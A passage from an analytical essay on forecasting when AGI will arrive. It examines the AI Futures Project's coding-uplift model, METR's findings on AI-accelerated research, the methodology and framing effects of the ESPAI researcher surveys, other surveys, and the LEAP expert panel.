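The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, has modeled this feedback loop. One milestone in the model is the automated coder, which replaces a company's software engineers. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. At a later stage, AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to what most people mean by AGI if they leave out physical work.

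The model estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would require, then simulates how quickly a leading company could get there with AI helping along the way. Its authors originally based the compute requirement on METR's time horizons, but they were unhappy with this because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs or whether the trend will curve upwards. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the requirement, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a software engineer.

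Coding uplift is their favourite, and a simplified version fits in two lines. The authors assume that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially:

u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the present uplift, d is the doubling time of the gain (uplift minus 1), and t is the time from now. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Growth in the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the estimated date is May 2028.

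| Uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | May 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 | Spring 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 1.04 | Spring 2030 | Early 2034 |

If the five-month doubling time is right, the automated coder arrives in 2030 even with an uplift of 1.04, the lowest in METR's follow-up experiment. The doubling time is the weaker input. Kokotajlo based it partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, and lengthened it in deference to colleagues. If employees' enthusiasm grew between surveys, the gain would appear to double faster than it does, though a constant exaggeration wouldn't matter much.

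All three anchors gave similar dates, which the paper treats as somewhat encouraging. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because horizons, uplift and revenue all rise when models get better at coding, and the same people judged what level of each would be enough.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Not given |
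| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Not given |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the change mainly to faster growth in time horizons and to new models that had stayed on the faster trend. The August change was small by comparison and coincided with better methods. They were still very uncertain in both months. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

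The November change was much larger. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the three, put his median for a superhuman AI researcher around the end of 2028. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that they all thought such an AI was likely to arrive in 2027 unless there was a large deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic.

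The forecasters have moved their dates earlier three times in under a year. If they had used the evidence well each time, the next revision should have been about as likely to move them later as earlier. Either the news has been unusually one-sided or the forecasters had been reacting too slowly.

### From a doubling to 2027

The estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power of 0.8) is based on METR's doubling and its guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. This is a stronger claim than a 1.7-fold gain in productivity, because progress also depends on compute, which AI assistance doesn't increase. If labour and compute count equally, so that doubling both doubles progress, researchers would have to become nearly three times as productive (1.7 squared) to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

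The model had not expected anything like this. Even on Kokotajlo's settings, it gave a chance of less than 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The authors therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and those gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. They also tried several simpler methods:

| What the authors extrapolate | Superhuman AI researcher |
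|---|---|
| Simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The extrapolation to 2027 assumes that progress gets no faster than it has been lately, so the date doesn't depend on a runaway loop. But it depends on taste improving along with benchmark scores, and the doubling METR found is for well-specified tasks, where someone else has already done much of the choosing. In METR's newest tests, models were weaker at work that calls for judgment. A company could have models that run experiments superbly and still want its best researchers to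 decide which experiments to run.

Treating 1.7 as exact also poses a statistical problem, because it ignores the model's prediction. When a model assigns a result a probability of less than 4%, and the measurement is very uncertain, the true value probably lies somewhere between the prediction and the measurement. METR's low figure of 1.3 would imply a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2, and its figure for all developers, 1.4, would imply about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. If the true value is near these lower figures, METR's report would give little reason to change a forecast.

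Several methods point to 2027, but most of them use METR's figure or Anthropic's internal data, so an error at one company would affect them together. One of the methods gives 2028. METR's report is good evidence that the superhuman AI researcher will come earlier than forecasters thought in the summer, but it doesn't make 2027 more likely than not unless the doubling is real, mostly due to AI, and representative of the parts of research that people still do best.

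If a superhuman AI researcher arrived two years later than the 2027 date, at the end of 2029, it would still have two years of the five-year window left to help bring about AGI. If METR's range holds and the pace stays constant, the window contains between 6.5 and 15 years of progress at the earlier rate. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That calculation ignores any constraint that has not yet slowed progress, but even the bottom of METR's range shortens a long timeline noticeably.

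The report has already changed some minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Dwarkesh Patel, whose objection about learning on the job implied an even chance by 2032, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remain.

### Where researchers part

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

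Seventeen of them described roughly the same path, from AI that speeds up programming, to AI that handles parts of a project, to AI that runs whole research cycles. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed some doubt that it would become explosive. Field says the disagreement is over whether the process would be "recursive", meaning that each improvement makes the next one come faster.

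Twelve of the 21 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected existing trends to continue until AI matched human AI researchers, and the other nine expected a major obstacle. Most researchers at frontier companies expected no such obstacle, while academics were more divided. Eleven interviewees mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having ideas, and often thought having ideas would be harder for AI. Two thought the bottleneck was telling good ideas from bad, since models can already produce plenty of both.

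These doubts are about research taste, which is also the weakest part of the argument for 2027. AI has become much better at carrying out research since the interviews, but nearly everyone expected that, so the improvement does less to settle the disagreement than its size suggests.

The interviewees explained the split in several ways. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier company. Once there, they see new models months before outsiders do and watch earlier objections fail. Their employers also profit from optimism. Academics face their own pressures, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers therefore have better information but also stronger reasons to overrate progress, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributes to their views.

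The interviews are useful for the arguments they contain, but the percentages mean little. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 took part. They found some participants by searching for papers using phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and others through personal contacts, so people interested in the subject were more likely to be included. An AI model also sorted the transcripts into the categories used for some of the counts.

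### Whether a deliberate slowdown would matter

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows down much on purpose, but some of the people best placed to slow down say they want to. Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal that month. According to Field, 1,224 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools to pace automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

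A pause would push AGI past the five-year window only if it lasted longer than the time between the forecast date and the end of the window. The forecaster who thinks AGI is eight ordinary years away, and who expects AI to keep progressing at twice the ordinary pace, expects AGI in late 2030 if there is no pause. A six-month pause would move her date to mid-2031, still inside the window, and an 18-month pause would move it to mid-2032, outside the window. A rule that held the field to its ordinary pace without stopping it would move her date to late 2034. For someone who expects AGI in 2028, the pause would have to last three years or more to change her answer.

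These figures hold only if everyone stops all research. If one company paused alone, it would delay the first AGI by no more than its lead over the next company. If it paused only its large training runs, its researchers could keep looking for better algorithms and recover much of the lost time when training resumed. A voluntary pause of a few months would therefore push AGI past the five-year window only in forecasts that already place it near the end of 2031.

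An international agreement could last longer, but somebody would have to verify it. One of Field's interviewees at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and Field says the necessary technology does not yet exist at scale. Secrecy would make verification harder, and half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view expected companies to keep research-capable AI for internal use. The acceleration at Anthropic is already clearest in unreleased models.

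A long slowdown probably won't happen, but forecasters should still allow for one. A forecaster who sees a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2031 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown agreement that lasts long enough to prevent it, should put the overall chance at 56%.

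## Surveys of AI researchers

The AI Futures Project's dates reflect the judgment of a few forecasters, and Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 researchers. Larger surveys are meant to measure what the field as a whole expects. The best known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round produced both the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the 2116 date for the full automation of labour.

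AI Impacts calculated both years from the survey answers, and no respondent had to name either one. Each respondent typed three numbers into a web form. AI Impacts turned these numbers into curves, combined the curves, and took the year in which the combined curve reached 50%. Its choices in this process can shift the date by anywhere from almost nothing to decades.

### Who receives an invitation

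For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. The invitation described the survey vaguely so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be much more likely than others to take part. Over about two weeks in October, 2,778 people responded, 15% of those with working addresses. AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, but 95% of respondents apparently reached the end.

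In a pilot, Grace and her co-authors offered one group $50 and another nothing. The first group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers offered everyone $50. The final response rate of 15% is unremarkable for a survey of this size. The researchers cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, and about 10% is normal when an invitation goes to more than 20,000 people.

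Half of the respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, so the sample probably includes many doctoral students. It probably misses much of the staff of frontier companies, who publish less than they used to and see new models before anyone else.

The earlier rounds invited only authors from NeurIPS and ICML. Widening the list of conferences doesn't seem to have mattered, since the 2023 respondents from those two gave much the same answers as everyone else. Answers differed more by where respondents had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a survey that reached more of them would report an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind.

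To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gives each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation, or about 9% and 4% of those invited. Random selection makes the results a little noisier but does not bias them.

### Two ways of asking the same question

Half of the respondents got what AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities version. It asks how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the fixed-years version, which asks how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions use 50 years in place of 40. The difference crept in by mistake in an early round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

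The two versions ought to give the same result. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "20 years" to one and "50%" to the other. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers:

| What the question fixed | Middle answer | Range covering the middle 70% of answers |
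|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
| 50% chance | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| 90% chance | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| Within 10 years | 10% | 0 to 50% |
| Within 20 years | 30% | 4 to 75% |
| Within 40 years | 50% | 10 to 95% |

The first group's median estimate of the time until a 50% chance was 20 years. The second group's median estimates were a 30% chance at 20 years and a 50% chance at 40 years. A computer had assigned people to the groups at random, so the two groups presumably held the same views, and the wording alone doubled the time to a 50% chance.

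This is a framing effect, in which different wordings of the same question get different answers. It appears on other questions too. The median respondent given fixed years saw an even chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, but about 85% of the answers from people given fixed probabilities put the even chance earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the fixed-years version gave later dates in every round. In the 2023 survey, the combined curve for HLMI reached 50% in 2040 with fixed probabilities and in 2057 with fixed years.

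Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore partly a compromise between two different answers. One possible cause of the difference is that people asked about 10, 20 and 40 years assume the event falls somewhere in that range, whereas people who have to supply the years themselves start counting from the present.

The table also shows that researchers disagree widely. In the first group, 15% put the date of an even chance seven years away or less, and another 15% put it fifty or more years away. Few seem to know how divided the field is. In a separate question, 44% of respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot".

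### Fitting a curve to three answers

The gamma distribution that AI Impacts fits to each respondent's three points has two adjustable numbers:

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k)

Here t is the number of years from the survey, and f(t) is the respondent's probability density at that time. The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ sets how far it stretches over time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The area under the curve up to year t is the chance that HLMI arrives by then.

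Suppose a respondent gives the three middle answers from the first half of the table: 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A program tries different values of k and θ. For each pair, it adds up the squared differences between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's, and it keeps the pair with the smallest total. With k at about 1.5 and θ at about 17 years, the curve gives 10%, 50% and 88%, which is close to the respondent's answers.

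The curve fits other respondents' answers badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot pass through every set of three points. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The program accepts this fit because the gap is only ten percentage points, and its square is tiny. In odds, however, the gap is between 9 to 1 and several thousand to 1. A gamma curve also always rises towards 100% eventually, so it cannot represent someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that HLMI never comes.

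These flaws have very little effect on the headline date. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with a more flexible curve that passes through all three points, and the combined result barely changed. The gamma distribution had already fit most people's answers acceptably.

### Combining the curves

AI Impacts then combines the individual curves into one by averaging everyone's probability that HLMI has arrived by each year. An alternative is to take the median probability for each year. The two methods can give different results, even with only three forecasters.

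| Chance of HLMI by | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Third forecaster | 5% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 35% | 45% | 50% | 57% | 63% |
| Median | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

For the same forecasts, the average reaches 50% in 2060 and the median in 2080. The average gets there earlier because the first forecaster's near-certainty raises it. The median matches the second forecaster's estimate, and would be the same if the first forecaster had been much less confident.

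One forecaster can also pull the average down. If the third forecaster never went above 40%, the average could never rise above 80%, however sure the other two became. Adamczewski finds both effects in the real data. For every milestone he plots, the median starts below the average and later overtakes it.

The more obvious method, averaging people's dates without using the curves, fails because some respondents write "never" or "infinity", which AI Impacts records as 100 million years. As a result, the mean number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000. Four answers of "never" among the roughly 860 people who received that version would be enough to produce a mean that large.

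Adamczewski also considers the geometric mean of odds, a method that gives more weight to extreme views. If two forecasters give an event 1% and 10%, the ordinary average is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first forecaster lowers her figure to 0.1%, the ordinary average hardly changes, but the geometric method gives 1%. This is an advantage if she has good reason to be so sure. But a single answer of 0% can make the whole result 0%, and many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%.

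His preferred version uses the median and pools the answers about tasks with those about occupations, because he thinks the two questions describe nearly the same event.

| Answers used | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI) | Average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (full automation) | Average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, with equal weight | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

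His figure of 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116. The year 2843 is printed correctly. It is so late because a sizeable minority thinks full automation will take many centuries, which pushes the average back. Their answers also explain why the pooled curve reaches 80% before either of the others, since the median is unaffected by how late the latest answers are.

Pooling accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. When Adamczewski keeps the two questions apart, his method gives 50% dates very similar to the published ones. He has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the average. His case for pooling is partly about how the results are reported. Among twenty articles that cited the 2023 results, seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks,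 2047, and none gave only the date for occupations, 2116. Someone who relied on these articles would probably not learn about the later date.

One analyst who pooled experts' forecasts would prefer that nobody quote a single year. A quarter of the experts in his data gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. He suggests a summary such as "unlikely by 2048, likely by 2103", which is much more accurate than a single year.

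### Results since 2012

Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI more loosely than ESPAI does, requiring it to cover only most professions. They approached four groups, including participants in conferences on AGI and the theory of AI, who had shown more than the usual interest in the subject. Their dates for HLMI are therefore not strictly comparable with ESPAI's, though the table lists them next to each other.

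| Survey | Responses | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 to 2050 | Not asked |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed for six years. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey from late 2019, that date was 2060, and people new to such surveys had similar views to those who had answered in 2016. ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following spring, and by October 2023 the estimated date was 13 years earlier.

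Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' forecasts for HLMI moved earlier by much more than their forecasts for individual tasks. Of the 32 tasks included in both surveys, they moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. They expected most of those tasks within about ten years, so one year is roughly a tenth of the wait. The expected wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. A change in respondents' general mood seems to have affected their answers about HLMI more than their answers about specific tasks.

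Researchers' views on what would follow HLMI hardly changed between the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In each, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up explosively within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The median chance that AI would be vastly better than people thirty years after HLMI rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022, and stayed there in 2023. The median respondent in each survey also thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. Researchers therefore took the feedback loop seriously well before there was any sign of one, but most did not expect it to be sudden.

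AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers taking part, but did not publish the report until September 2026. When AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked in July for surveys from 2024 or 2025, Grace replied that the results should be out soon. Todd highlights the respondents' estimate that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved such a problem in the month the report came out. The 2023 respondents had put this 27 years away, in 2050, so if AI Impacts combined the answers in the same way both times, researchers had become slightly more pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics.

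The new report was already out of date when it was published, because it reflects what researchers thought in December 2024. At that point OpenAI had only just released the full version of o1, METR had not yet published its time horizons, and coding agents were still a novelty. Most people still quote the previous round, from October 2023. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, gave that round's figure of 2047 as the latest survey result.

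### Why the two dates are 69 years apart

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation probably comes from the questions themselves, which differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Chance is an unlikely cause, because the date for full automation was more than sixty years later in all three rounds for which Grace and colleagues give both dates. Differences between respondents are also unlikely to be the cause, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

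Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Without that instruction, a respondent who expected a world war or a long ban on AI research would give a later date. This is unlikely to explain much of the 69-year gap, because very few researchers can have been so sure of such a disaster.

Grace and her co-authors also suggest that people think of physical work when they read about occupations. Their own data offer some evidence against this. Before asking about full automation, they asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts and media with 39. Nurses and surgeons work with their hands, but most of these respondents seem to have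 had desk jobs in mind, quite possibly their own.

Confusion between feasibility and adoption probably explains more, since even specialists overlook the instruction to ignore adoption. In a review of the subject, Sarma and colleagues, who are professional forecasters, write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey's definition excludes deployment. A busy researcher filling in a web form can certainly make the same mistake.

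The order of the questions may matter even more. Respondents asked about HLMI saw its definition straight away. Those asked about full automation of labour first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be automated last. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they were asked about "all occupations", and labour isn't fully automated until the last job is. The HLMI definition's "every task" is just as demanding, but nothing prompted respondents to think of the hardest task.

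The 2023 forecasts for mathematics suggest that many of them didn't look. Respondents put AI's solution of a long-standing open problem in 2050, three years after the date for machines that beat people at every task, mathematics included. Somebody who had checked one answer against the other would have had to change at least one of them. (Different people answered the two questions, so no single person need have been inconsistent.)

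If this is right, the 2116 date comes from people who had thought harder about the question, but it isn't necessarily the better forecast. Thinking of the hardest case helps only if people know how hard it is. Respondents ranked mathematicians' work among the hardest cases, yet AI could do it decades before the dates they gave. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, points out that both dates also assume a very high bar, which makes them less useful for judging whether AGI will arrive by 2031. A researcher could expect AGI in the ordinary sense by 2030 and still honestly answer 2047 for HLMI.

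### Surveys that did not ask for a year

People often bring up three other surveys in arguments about dates, though what they measured is something else.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received survey responses from 475 people for a report on the future of AI research, published in March 2025. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The question is about a method and mentions no date, so the figure does not show that AGI is far off, although sceptics cite it as evidence of that. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new idea to produce AGI in 2029, or answer "likely" and expect present methods to take until 2070.

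The phrase "current AI approaches" has also become harder to interpret. In early 2025, one respondent might have taken it to mean larger models trained on more text, while another included reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which were then quite new. Both could now claim to have been right. The first could point out that companies needed more than pretraining, while the second's claim would depend on whether add-on memory and teams of agents count as the same approach.

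In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a survey they ran at University College London (UCL) to find out whether the public debate, which a few powerful voices dominate, represents what researchers think. They got 4,260 responses and believe theirs is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. They asked their questions in the summer of 2024, before the first reasoning models (Tech Brew, 2025). About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, but they were not asked when they expected this to happen.

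The UCL and AAAI results are compatible, although they look contradictory. A researcher can believe that the field will eventually reach AGI, but not by making today's systems bigger. Yann LeCun, who expects human-level AI but not from language models, would presumably agree with both majorities. Together, the surveys suggest that researchers' scepticism in 2024 was largely about how AGI would be built.

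The most recent of the three is about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 35% of respondents said a slower pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 27% chose the current pace and 38% a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted a good deal since then, but the questions are too different to measure by how much. The new result also does not show when researchers expect AGI, since a researcher might want a slowdown because she expects it in two years or because she thinks present systems already do enough damage.

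### Objections, and how AI Impacts replies

A commenter called lilly, replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results in pictures, doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate could be worth much. The commenter argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about the risks of AI, so they may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. Such a difference between the people who answer a survey and the group they should represent is called selection bias.

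A low response rate could bias the results substantially if the people who didn't respond hold different views from those who did. In the fixed-years version, respondents gave HLMI an average chance of 35% within 20 years. If the 85% who didn't respond would have averaged 25%, the average for all invited authors would be about 26%. A ten-point difference between the two groups is possible, and no one could detect it from the published answers.

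AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025, describes a check for non-response bias. The team compared demographic details of a large number of people who had not responded with those of people who had, and found no sign of a bias large enough to change the results much. The check has some value because opinion varies with background, as the 11-year difference for people educated in Asia shows. But two researchers of the same age, country and specialty can still disagree about AGI, and the one who finds the subject silly is probably less willing to spend time on a survey about it. The vague invitation and the $50 protect better against this bias, since the money gives uninterested people a reason to take part and the invitation doesn't put them off.

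A second complaint is that the questions assume someone will build HLMI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes this objection and reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part. The questions about HLMI's effects do tell people to suppose that it exists, but the problem is much smaller for the questions about dates. A person who doubted that HLMI was possible could write "never" in one version and 0% in the other, and at least 15% of those who received the second version gave 0% for the first ten years. If many people like Dietterich declined to take part, however, selection bias would make the dates too early.

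Grace replies to concerns about framing effects that AI Impacts discovered them itself, repeats every version of the question in each round, and points out the differences when it reports the results. She adds that the questions have stayed almost identical, so changes in the answers over time are meaningful even if the dates themselves are doubtful. She thinks most critics have misunderstood basic things about the method. Her argument about comparisons between rounds is a good one. If a fault in the wording makes every answer ten years too late, it will do so in each round, and the 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 will be the same. But someone who wants to know whether AGI will exist by 2031 needs the dates themselves to be accurate, and repeating every version of the question doesn't establish which one is right.

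The UCL team has a more basic objection. O'Donovan and colleagues oppose asking researchers for probabilities of this kind, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, argues that researchers' views are valuable for something other than prediction. There is reason to doubt that the numbers are as precise as they look. In 2023, 196 ESPAI respondents gave at least one set of answers in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe fell by a factor of nearly a million when they first saw example odds for other rare events.

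Surveys that don't use probabilities need a substitute. Words such as "soon" or "unlikely" hide disagreements that numbers reveal, and researchers who agree that AGI is inevitable may still disagree about whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2130. The UCL approach is probably better for learning what worries researchers or what they want governments to do.

A final difficulty, which AI Impacts and its critics both recognize, is that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting. Knowing how to train a neural network is different from knowing when somebody will train one that can do everything, which also depends on money, chips and politics. Grace and colleagues write that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and that experts in other fields have often forecast badly. They hope that errors will partly cancel out when thousands of guesses are averaged.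 Averaging can cancel errors that point in different directions, but not an error that most people share, such as expecting the next decade to look like the last one. The framing effects show that a few words can push a whole group's answers the same way. Researchers also get no feedback on a forecast for 2047, so they have little chance to learn from it. Panels such as LEAP try to make up for this by also asking about events in the near future and including people with a record of accurate forecasts.

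## Expert panels, superforecasters and prediction platforms

A survey records what a few thousand people think in a single month. When a later survey gives an earlier date, it's hard to tell whether researchers changed their minds or different researchers answered. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 partly to avoid this problem. LEAP sends the same people a new survey about AI roughly every month, asks them to explain their answers in writing, and gives prizes for accuracy. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, lets users revise their forecasts at any time.

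### Who sits on the panel

The institute wanted experts whom a government might consult, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It looked for highly cited computer scientists, economists who study new technology, people who had worked on frontier models or at well-funded AI companies, and researchers at policy institutes. To get enough participants, it widened its search to about 4,000 people, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. Those invited could also recommend colleagues. In all, 339 experts took part in the first three surveys, or waves.

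The 7% take-up rate is less than half the response rate of the 2023 ESPAI, though LEAP involves years of work instead of one session. The people who accepted also differed from those on the institute's original list. Among first-wave respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of people on the list. Many members of this philosophical and social movement work on the risks of AI. Leading AI laboratories employed 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of people on the list.

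Murphy and his co-authors correct for this with raking, a standard method in opinion polling. A program adjusts respondents' weights until the panel matches the list on one characteristic, then does the same for the next, and repeats the cycle until the panel closely matches the list on all of them. This roughly doubles the weight of each laboratory employee. The correction hardly changed the main results, which suggests that imbalances in characteristics such as age, experience and employer had not distorted them much. Raking can't correct the results if the laboratory staff who expect AGI soonest were too busy to join.

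The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They receive $83 per survey and the experts receive $167, but in the first three waves the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for the median expert.

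Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers in those waves. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so this doesn't show that staff at frontier companies agree with the other groups. Individual experts disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

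### Prizes and resolution criteria

LEAP bases its accuracy prizes on proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Under one such rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a panellist thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected penalty is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). If she says 90% instead, it rises to 0.25.

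Resolution criteria are the written conditions someone uses to decide whether a forecast event happened, and small details in them can matter a lot. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not meet the criteria because Anthropic had already released both models.

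Prizes can also reward forecasts only once the outcome is known. Nobody will win one this decade for a good forecast about 2050, so forecasters have the least incentive to think hard about the dates people most want to know. The institute plans to study whether people who do well on its short-term questions give different long-term answers from other participants.

### What the panel expected in spring 2026

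The institute asked for AGI dates in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI, in short, as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, within a cost limit. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They also gave the year they expected this, assuming it happened at all.

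The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100. The table shows the experts' dates and what those dates imply for someone who held the median view throughout.

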